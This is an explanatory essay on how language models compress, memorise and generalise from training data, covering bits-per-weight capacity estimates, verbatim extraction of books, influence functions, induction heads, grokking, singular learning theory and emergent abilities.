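The best-known version of the compression idea is the science fiction writer Ted Chiang's *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023). It begins with a Xerox photocopier that changed the numbers on a floor plan. The rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy showed 14.13 for all three. To save space, the machine had stored one image for all the labels it classed as similar. Chiang argues that chatbots' false statements arise in much the same way, as plausible substitutes for details lost in compression.

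He imagines squeezing the web into one per cent of its size. That proportion is realistic, because the weights in the illustration above took up about 2.5% of the space of the text. The comparison also explains why a model can give the gist of a page but get a date wrong.

The compression analogy works less well for what a model does with new material. A JPEG file holds one picture, and the program that opens it contains no information about any particular picture. A language model's weights serve as both file and program, and they can be applied to text that was never in the training data and, in Chinchilla's case, even to photographs.

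Chiang anticipates part of this objection. He writes that the best way to compress a file of a million sums would probably be to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator, which could also solve sums that were never in the file. He thought language models had not done this, because GPT-3 got only about 10% of five-digit sums right. But GPT-3 was one model from 2020, and later models add such numbers reliably.

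He also proposed a test of the analogy. Saving a JPEG repeatedly makes it worse, so the analogy would no longer apply once models produced text as good as the text they learned from. Qiu and colleagues write that distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, is increasingly central to training language models. Finzi and colleagues cite evidence that synthetic data improve models' abilities. Neither fact proves that models write as well as the text they learned from, because developers can select the best samples and a weaker model can learn from a stronger one. But repeated copying is clearly not degrading models the way repeated saving degrades a JPEG.

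### Does compression make a network unreadable?

A good code removes redundancy, which readers rely on. English has a lot of it, which is why people can read a sentence with letters missing. The seven bits 0100001 have none. They divide into 0, 10, 000 and 1, one group for each token, but nothing marks the boundaries, and the meaning of each group depends on the model's probabilities at that point. If weights were a code of this kind, we shouldn't expect to be able to read them.

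Trained weights are far from the shortest code for a model's behaviour, so tight packing cannot be the reason people fail to read them. When Delétang and colleagues ran gzip on the 16-bit weights of a small transformer, the file shrank only to 92.2% of its size. But gzip has to preserve every bit, whereas a network only needs to keep its behaviour. Quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer possible values, can reduce them to 4 bits or fewer with little loss in performance, so at least three-quarters of the bits in a 16-bit weight are nearly irrelevant to what the model does. Pruning removes many weights altogether, and Qiu and colleagues' code is shorter still.

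The redundancy that trained weights do contain is of little use to a reader. For example, specifying the arbitrary order of the 2,048 neurons in one layer of the original transformer takes about 19,600 bits, none of which carry information about language. Redundancy in written English follows conventions that the reader knows, but nothing in training makes the weights follow such conventions, because the loss measures how good the predictions are, not how easily people can follow the computation.

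Compression can make things easier to understand. Blier and Ollivier cite the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's view that "comprehension is compression". A calculator program is shorter and clearer than a million sums, just as the counting explanation of the exclusive-or network is shorter and clearer than its nine weights. The code of Qiu and colleagues is much shorter than the weights but harder to understand. It lists the positions of selected samples, and a person could learn almost nothing about the model from that list without running the training again.

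## How much of the training data stays in the weights?

A model that reproduces a sentence from its training data may not have stored that sentence. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training text that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits. A model could have kept those digits, or it could have learned to multiply. Morris and colleagues therefore count as memorised only the information that general patterns do not already supply. They measure it by comparing two code lengths for the same text:

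memorised bits = code length with a reference model − code length with the reference and trained models together

The reference model represents the general patterns. For ordinary text, it is a larger model trained on much more data. The second term uses whichever of the two models encodes the text in fewer bits. If the reference model encodes a passage in 200 bits and the trained model encodes it in 150, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it. This can be an underestimate, because the reference model was also trained on the passage, and anything both models memorised counts as a general pattern.

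### Random strings and invented people

Random text avoids this problem because it has no patterns to learn. Morris and colleagues trained small transformers, with between 100,000 and 20 million weights, on strings of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so each string takes 704 bits. The models memorized small sets of strings completely. With larger sets, the total number of bits stored levelled off, and the team took the highest total as the model's capacity. One model with 6.86 million weights stored 25.1 million bits (equivalent to about 36,000 strings), or 3.65 bits per weight.

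The paper's main estimate is 3.6 bits per weight. Across 16 combinations of width and depth, the average was 3.51 for 16-bit weights, with individual models between 2.86 and 3.94. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average by only 0.32 bits, to 3.83.

An earlier experiment gave a lower figure. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects and employers. These facts come to about 47 bits per person. From each model's accuracy, Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the fewest bits it could have stored. This minimum was about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per weight when each fact appeared 100 times.

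Morris and colleagues count every bit a model saves on any token of a fixed string, while Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, although their models also had to learn to recognise those facts in many different wordings. Repetition also matters. Under Morris and colleagues' training schedule, a model could train on each of 36,000 strings more than 50,000 times. With eight million strings, it could train on each one only about 250 times, and the model they examined in that case filled little more than half its capacity.

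*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar test with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per weight. The rest of the training data also affects how much a model retains. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts useless text with one part biographies, and presented each fact 100 times, capacity for the facts fell to a twentieth. When they marked the useful text with a special token, capacity fell only by half.

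### Storage and data in one model

Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The calculation below uses 3.6 bits per weight, along with the earlier figures of 31 bits per token for plain text and 3.75 for compressed text.

| | Calculation | Size | Multiple of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the weights | 8 billion × 3.6 bits | 3.6 gigabytes | 1 |
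| Training text, compressed | 15 trillion × 3.75 bits | 7 terabytes | about 2,000 |
| Training text, uncompressed | 15 trillion × 31 bits | 58 terabytes | about 16,000 |

(Morris and colleagues also put the data at about 7 terabytes on disk. That is less than half a byte per token, too little for uncompressed text.)

The weights have room for about one bit per 520 tokens. This estimate is rough because Llama 3 8B is 400 times larger than the largest model in the random-string experiments. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, warn against treating 3.6 bits per weight as a general fact about language models. But even if all 16 bits of every weight stored text, the compressed training data would still be over 400 times too large to fit.

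### From memorising to generalising

A model trained on real text can save bits by storing passages or by learning patterns that many passages share. Morris and colleagues trained models on different amounts of web text with duplicates removed. As the amount of text approached a model's capacity, its predictions of unseen text got worse. Once the text exceeded the capacity, memorisation fell and those predictions improved rapidly. They suggest this may be because a model without room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages.

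Copying also declined as training sets grew. Models trained on very small sets could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens, while those trained on the largest sets completed training passages about as often as passages that weren't in their training data.

These experiments compare models trained on different amounts of data. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) instead follows three small transformers as they learn an artificial language. The language has 60 tokens, ten in each of six categories called A, B, C, D, E and U. Every string contains one token from each of A to E, in that order, with a U token at the beginning or the end.

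An untrained model gives all 60 tokens equal probability, so encoding a string takes 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits. A model that has learned only the grammar needs 6 × log₂ 10 bits to specify one of ten tokens six times, plus 1 bit for the position of U, for a total of 20.93 bits. The training data contained half of the 100,000 possible ABCDE combinations. A model that had also memorised which half could encode each string containing one of those combinations in one bit less, or 19.93 bits.

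Early in training, the code lengths for familiar and unseen strings fell together towards 20.93 bits in all three models. In the smallest model, both stayed close to that level. In the middle one, the code lengths for familiar strings later fell below it, while those for unseen strings gradually rose above it. The split was much wider in the largest model, which eventually gave almost every familiar string a shorter code than the unseen strings.

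Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that models memorise until they are full and only then generalise. They clearly show the order of learning for this language, but their results also fit a limit on capacity. A list of which half of the combinations appeared takes about 100,000 bits. Judging by their dimensions, the three models have roughly 2,000, 30,000 and 200,000 weights. At 3.6 bits per weight, they could store about 7,000, 110,000 and 720,000 bits, so the smallest can hold far less than the list needs and the largest far more.

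Capacity therefore seems to limit how much a model can eventually memorise, but whether it memorises or generalises first depends on the task. This grammar is simple enough to learn early, whereas on modular addition a network can memorise its examples long before it generalises.

### Measuring verbatim recall

Real training data contain many copies of popular texts, which makes models more likely to memorise them. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 torrented books. The models known to have trained on Books3 include Meta's Llama models.

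The team gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even if the model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, p is only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which means one expected success in 1,000 attempts. They repeated the calculation starting at every tenth character, then measured how much of the book the extracted passages covered.

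A fluent model might conceivably reach 0.1% by guessing. To check, the team tested Llama models on books published after the models' training data ended. In one novel from 2025, no passage outside the copyright notice reached 10⁻¹³%.

The table gives the share of two books that three models could reproduce, at two stricter thresholds. Both books were in all three models' training data.

| Model | Book | p at least 1% | p at least 50% |
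|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most models reproduced very little of most books, but there were exceptions. Only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, yet the model had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Longer prompts can also extract more of the memorised text. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, extending the prompt from 50 to 800 tokens raised the extractable share from about 12.5% to nearly 80%.

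In the most extreme case, Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 70B with "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used a procedure that searches for the most probable continuation. The model generated a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page *Harry Potter* book. The only other help was a program that supplied the next chapter heading whenever the model would otherwise have stopped.

A model's weights can hold whole books because each book takes up little space. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, or about 270,000 bits at one bit per character. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights could hold over 900,000 novels of that length if it stored nothing else.

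### When do weights contain a copy?

Lemley and Cooper ask whether such weights contain a copy in the legal sense. Llama 3.1 70B reliably reproduces *Harry Potter* from a short prompt, so they expect a court would probably find a copy in the model. Thousands of attempts to extract *Sandman Slim* produced no significant part of it, and Lemley and Cooper see no copy there in any meaningful legal sense. US courts have not yet decided how to treat works between these extremes, which a model reproduces only occasionally, perhaps once in hundreds or thousands of attempts.

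One test of whether a text is stored in the weights is how much of it the user has to supply. Microsoft Word can produce *Hamlet* only if somebody types it in. When six tokens are enough to produce a 304-page book, nearly all the information must come from the weights. A model can also keep facts about a book without its wording. When Lemley and Cooper gave Llama the opening of *Sandman Slim*, its continuation differed from the book but correctly named the main character, whose name was not in the prompt.

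In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics, while the High Court in London ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty Images' pictures. The courts considered different models and evidence, and Lemley and Cooper report that the Munich ruling is under appeal. In July 2026, the Munich court also ordered the music generator Suno to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court again treated memorisation in the model as copying and compared it to a JPEG or MP3 file.

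### Tracing an output back to its sources

Extraction tests whether a model can reproduce a known text. Training-data attribution starts from an output and looks for the training examples that may have contributed to it. The survey by Barez and colleagues covers both text matching and methods that estimate influence.

OLMoTrace finds long stretches of an OLMo model's answer that occur word for word in the model's public training data, and displays the documents that contain them. A match shows that the model could have learned the wording from those documents, but not that it did. The search misses documents whose content the model has paraphrased.

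Influence functions estimate what would have changed if training had left out a particular example. Retraining a large model once for each example would be far too expensive, so researchers use the slopes of the loss at the end of training:

change in weights ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × gradient of the loss on the omitted example

Here n is the number of training examples, and H is a table of how each weight's gradient changes as any weight changes. Multiplying the result by the gradient of the loss on an output gives the estimated effect on that output.

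For example, a model might have a single weight, w, and always predict w. If its training examples are 2, 4 and 9 and the loss is half the average squared error, training sets w to their average, 5. The gradient for the example 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, and H is 1, so the formula predicts that omitting the 9 would change w by −4/3, to 3.67. Retraining without the 9 would actually give 3. The estimate is poor because one example in three has a large effect, and it would be almost exact for one in a thousand.

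For a model with 8 billion weights, H has 64 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is generally not true of large models. Despite these problems, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method in 2023 to models with up to 52 billion weights. In smaller models, the most influential passages tended to share words with the output, while in larger models they were more often related to it in meaning.

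Both methods address what Søgaard calls training-opacity. They work like the doctor who explains a diagnosis by pointing to earlier patients. If influence estimates traced the prediction of "fish" to pages about Douglas Adams's novel, a stored title would be a more likely explanation than a general tendency to predict nouns. Researchers would still have to find the attention heads and neurons that retrieve the title. A general ability such as grammar may have no particular source, because removing any one sentence from the training data would change almost nothing.

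## How does training on prediction produce procedures nobody wrote?

A general ability lowers the loss a little on many examples, and it can take up far less space than a list of them. For example, a network might have to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. A table of all 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits, at log₂ 113 = 6.8 bits each, while the rule for adding takes one sentence. Gradient descent only follows the slope of the loss, so it never compares the two. But a growing table stops helping when the weights have no room for more entries or when the next example isn't in the table. From then on, the changes that still lower the loss are mostly those that help with many examples at once.

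### Copying from earlier in the text

Suppose a novel introduces a Mr Dursley, and "Mr" appears again a few lines later. A table of common word pairs would contain the names that usually follow "Mr", but not "Dursley". A bigger table could have an entry for every pair of tokens A and B, recording that B is likely to follow A if it did so earlier in the text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that table would have 2.5 billion entries. A single rule can replace all these entries: find the earlier A and predict the token that came after it.

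Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied the attention heads that carry out this rule. An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head. On the sequence A B … A, they work together like this:

1. At every position, the previous-token head attends to the token just before and adds a record of it to the residual stream. The stream at B now represents both "this token is B" and "the token before it was A".
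2. At the second A, the induction head's query represents A. Its keys represent the record of the previous token, not the token itself, so the query matches the key at B. If the score there is 6 and the scores at nine other positions are 0, softmax gives B 98% of the attention.
3. The value at B represents B itself. The head adds it to the stream at the second A, and the unembedding turns it into a higher score for B as the next token.

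These weights don't depend on a particular A or B, so the procedure works even for tokens that never appeared together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by showing a model a sequence of random tokens twice, since a table of common pairs would not help it predict the repeat.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* followed 34 transformers through training. It measured how much a model gained from context by comparing its loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Early in training the difference was under 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it rose to about 0.4, which means that the model typically gave the 500th token 1.5 times as much probability as the 50th, and it stayed there. Induction heads formed during the rise, and the overall loss fell visibly faster for a while. One-layer models, which cannot pass the output of one head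 to another, showed none of these changes.

The changes in individual predictions fit the copying rule, including its mistakes. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Timing alone cannot show that the heads caused the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to let each key include part of the previous token's key. The models then no longer needed a previous-token head to supply that information. One-layer models acquired the ability they had lacked, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the gain from context.

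Changing the data also changes which heads form. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, identified the tokens most closely tied to induction, mainly repeats of earlier sequences, and then retrained a two-layer model with 3 million weights. Induction heads hardly formed when those tokens counted for nothing in the loss. When the tokens counted four times as much as usual, the heads formed sooner, and models often had three instead of one or two. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that the time until an induction head emerges in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length.

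### Fitting the examples long before finding the rule

In a stranger case, from arithmetic, a network first succeeds by memorising a table of answers and later replaces it. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of operations with some of the entries missing. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 8 comes after 7. In one run, on division modulo 97, the network trained on half the table and got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half before 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get nearly all of that half right. They called this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

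The delay depended on the amount of data. When the network was learning to combine rearrangements of five objects from 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data lengthened training by 40–50%. On some operations, the network never generalised in the time allowed. It failed on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 even with 95% of the table.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 30% of the additions modulo 113. It soon got all of these right, and after about 10,000 passes through them it also got nearly all the others right.

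### Addition as rotation

The network adds numbers the way a clock adds hours. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the hand has gone past 12 and started again. The embedding turns each number a into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. The attention heads and neurons then combine the points for a and b:

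cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The last tables of weights rotate the result back by each possible answer c, which gives c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Here the angle is k(a + b − c)/113 turns. Since 113 is prime and k is smaller than 113, this is a whole number only if 113 divides a + b − c, which means c is the correct answer.

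The calculation is easy to follow for 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. With k = 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn. The cosines of 5 and 4 units are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22. That is the cosine of 9 units and also of 2 units, because seven units make a full turn. The scores for each possible answer are:

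| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer leads by 0.38. Adding k = 2 increases the lead to 1.60, because the two waves peak together only at the right answer. Modulo 113, extra frequencies matter more because a single frequency gives the closest wrong answers a score of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

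The researchers tested this account by changing the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. They also replaced the activations of 433 neurons with formulas in sines and cosines, and the loss rose by only 3%. The remaining 79 neurons fitted the formulas less well. Few explanations of a trained network are this short and faithful, and finding this one took a great deal of manual work even though the network had only one simple task.

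### What happens during the delay

Nanda and colleagues knew the finished procedure, so they could look for it in earlier snapshots. They used two progress measures, which track a mechanism as it forms. *Restricted loss* is the loss when the output keeps only the five frequencies, and it should be low if the network uses the circle. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed from the output, and it should be low if the network has memorised the pairs.

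| Phase | Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During the long plateau, the network was gradually switching from its memorised table to the circle, even for pairs it already got right. Its answers to unseen pairs improved only in the clean-up phase, as the memorised components disappeared.

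It is not obvious why a network would replace a table that already gives every training answer correctly. At 3.6 bits per weight, the network's roughly 226,000 weights can hold about 800,000 bits, and the training answers take only about 26,000, so lack of space cannot be the reason. Training also doesn't reward the network for answering unseen pairs.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a common addition to the update rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They multiplied each weight by 0.999, so a weight that received no gradient updates would fall to 37% of its size after 1,000 steps. Once the training loss is close to zero, the gradient is weak and the shrinking has a greater relative effect. The table and the circle both fit the training pairs, but the circle uses smaller weights. With less weight decay, the networks took much longer to generalise,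 and without any form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions) they did not generalise at all.

Weight decay is not the only possible cause, because Power and colleagues did not use it in their million-step run. They found that random noise in the updates also helped. Pulling the weights towards their starting values instead of zero worked too, though less well, so a preference for small weights is probably only part of the explanation.

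The size of the weights matters beyond arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced delayed generalisation on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks. They attribute the delay to large weights, which can let a network fit the training data perfectly while its loss on new data is still high.

A table needs larger weights with every pair added, while the circle needs the same weights for 1,000 pairs as for 10,000. This explains why Nanda and colleagues saw no delay when they provided enough data. In 2023, Varma and colleagues used the same reasoning to predict that a network that had already generalised would go back to memorising if it continued training on too few examples, and confirmed it.

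### One task, several procedures

Similar networks can learn different ways to add. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) uses the name Clock for the procedure described above and Pizza for an alternative in which the network averages the points for a and b instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint lies on a line whose angle depends on a + b, so it still identifies the answer. But its distance from the centre depends on a − b. If the two points are almost opposite, the midpoint is near the centre and that frequency provides little information about the sum. Whether networks learn the Clock or the Pizza changes sharply with their width and the strength of their attention, and they often run several imperfect Pizzas in parallel.

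Models can also perform induction in different ways. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in which an earlier head copies the *position* of the previous A and a later head attends to the position after it.

Whether two networks use different procedures depends partly on how detailed the description is. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, for example, the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 5 identify any number from 0 to 14. Each frequency in the networks similarly narrows down the answer, and only one number fits them all. This description is shorter and more general, but it leaves out the difference that makes some sums harder for a Pizza network.

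### Measuring how simple a solution is

When several procedures fit the training data, something has to determine which one a network ends up with. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, starts from how much room each solution occupies in the space of possible weights. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's. The *local learning coefficient* is

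λ = −log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)], as ε approaches zero

Wang and Murfet describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify weights that are half as far from the best loss. If the loss is w² for a single weight w, the values of w with loss at most ε span a range 2√ε wide. Halving ε shrinks that range to 2^(−1/2), or about 71%, of its width, so λ is 1/2. A solution with d weights that all matter separately has λ = d/2. The earlier network whose output is a·b·x has two weights, but only their product matters, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1. A lower λ means that more changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged.

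The theory concerns Bayesian learning, which gives every weight setting a probability based on how well it fits the data. With n training examples and an average loss of L, it favours the solution with the lowest

n·L + λ·log n

The terms correspond to the encoded data and the model in a two-part code. If two solutions have the same loss, the odds in favour of the simpler one are roughly n raised to the difference in λ. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 2, the odds are about a million to one.

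Gradient descent does not evaluate every setting, so this preference might not apply to it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it "a central open question" whether the theory predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects.

Recent experiments give the idea some support. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, estimated λ throughout training for 100 networks learning addition modulo 53. λ rose to a peak and then fell as the networks began to generalise, although the estimates used only the training pairs, which the networks already got right. But wider networks ended up with a higher λ than narrow ones, even though all of them generalised, so a network can generalise without finding the simplest solution.

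Wang and Murfet used λ to influence which procedure a network learned. They trained transformers to recognise whether brackets were correctly nested, as in (()()), but left out of the training data every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as )(. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. Only checking the nesting works on the omitted strings, and 100 networks averaged 31% accuracy on them.

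They then looked for training examples that would raise λ more for one procedure than for the other. Almost-nested strings with an extra pair of closing brackets at the end raised it for nesting, and after the networks were retrained with more of these strings, all 100 counted. Another set of strings, meant to make counting more complex, raised the average on the omitted strings to 50%. But λ fell for both procedures, and further for nesting, whereas the theory had predicted that it would rise for counting. The method can steer training in the intended direction even when the theory doesn't fully explain why.

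### Stages in language models

Researchers also use λ to divide the training of language models into stages. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) applied it to the same small transformer in which Wang and Murfet later modified induction. According to the summary in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), the model first learned common pairs of tokens and then longer patterns. It then formed previous-token heads, followed by the induction heads that depend on them. The researchers could not identify the main changes in a fifth stage.

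A cruder method needs only the model's outputs. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compared models' word probabilities with simple statistics of text. Early in training, the models' predictions increasingly followed the frequency of single words. Later they followed it less, and the frequency of five-word sequences mattered more. After the earliest steps, these statistics and a measure of similarity in meaning together accounted for at least half of the variation in the models' predictions. The method shows which patterns a model's predictions resemble, but not which components produce them.

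### From small networks to large models

The arithmetic experiments train on a few thousand examples, repeated thousands of times, with weight decay chosen to suit the task. Pre-training uses trillions of tokens and repeats most of them far less often. Barez and colleagues report that no study has shown that the numerical findings about grokking carry over directly to pre-training on that scale. Progress measures are also limited because researchers usually have to understand the finished mechanism before they can look for it in earlier snapshots. Most evidence from λ is similarly retrospective, since researchers have matched λ to known changes but have not yet used it to predict one.

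Some evidence from language models suggests that a mechanism can form before the ability it supports. Barez and colleagues describe models that developed attention patterns following grammatical structure before their scores on a grammar test improved. Suppressing those patterns delayed the improvement. In another study, models formed attention circuits for recalling facts while their factual knowledge was on a plateau, and that knowledge then improved rapidly.

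Of the learned procedures found in larger models, induction heads have the best evidence. Olsson and colleagues found them in a model with 13 billion weights, where some do more than copy. One attended to the matching words in earlier translations of a sentence. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. In both cases the head seems to match meanings instead of identical tokens. But Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their largest models, so for those models, the evidence that induction heads produce most of the gain from context is correlational. Other mechanisms that combine several heads may have formed at the same time.

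## Do capabilities appear suddenly?

When induction heads form, a model's ability to use context improves sharply, while its overall loss shows only a small bump. A similar mismatch appears as models get larger. The loss falls smoothly and predictably, but scores on some tests stay at the level of guessing and then rise steeply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases. It defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

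One test combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Another test, MMLU, asked multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Prompting a model to write out intermediate steps before answering also helped only at around 100 billion weights.

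Flat results at smaller sizes can mislead experts. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of word meanings in context, and its developers suspected the model's design was the cause. PaLM, a Google model with the same basic design and 540 billion weights, later did better than chance. But an ability doesn't always appear at the same size. Chinchilla did well on MMLU with a quarter as many weights as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, and a similar amount of training computation.

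### Jumps that come from the scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that these jumps come from the way researchers measure performance. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time gets the whole answer right 35% of the time. At 99% per token, it gets the whole answer right 90% of the time. If p is the probability of getting each token right, the loss per token is −ln p, so

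probability of a fully correct answer = p¹⁰ = e^(−10 × loss per token)

The table shows what happens if the loss halves each time a model becomes ten times larger.

| Relative size | Loss per token | One token right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

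The loss improves by the same factor in every row, but on a test of 100 questions the two smallest models would almost certainly score zero. A researcher who saw only the last column might conclude that the ability appeared somewhere above a relative size of 100. According to Quanta Magazine, when Schaeffer and his colleagues looked at individual digits in addition problems, the models improved gradually with size.

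Wei and colleagues had already noticed that, on six tasks with sudden jumps, the loss was improving even in small models whose scores had not moved. They had also argued that all-or-nothing scoring was an incomplete explanation, because many jumps occur on classification tests, where errors don't accumulate over a long answer.

A multiple-choice score still has a threshold, since each answer is either right or wrong. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) therefore tested partly trained models on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar set of questions in Chinese, with two continuous measures. These were the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. With four options, an even guess scores 0.75 and full confidence in the correct one scores 0. Both measures still improved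 sharply once the pre-training loss fell below a certain level. The choice of metric therefore explains only some of the reported jumps, as Barez and colleagues also conclude.

### Same size, different outcomes

Graphs of ability against model size usually show one model at each size, because training large models is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained small transformers on addition, using 200 random seeds at each size. A seed determines random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one of models that could add the longer numbers well and one of models that could not.

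Gradual progress can look sudden when scores fall into two clusters. Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and larger models succeed more often.

| Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31% | 5% |
| 45% | 43% | 5% |
| 55% | 52% | 90% |
| 70% | 65% | 90% |

The most common score jumps from 5% to 90%, although the chance of success rises by only ten percentage points. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their addition models. They also found that successful runs did appear abruptly, once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, so a graph with one model per size could greatly overestimate how large a model must be to learn a task.

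The clusters remained when the researchers scored each answer on a continuous measure, the highest loss on any of its tokens, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them.

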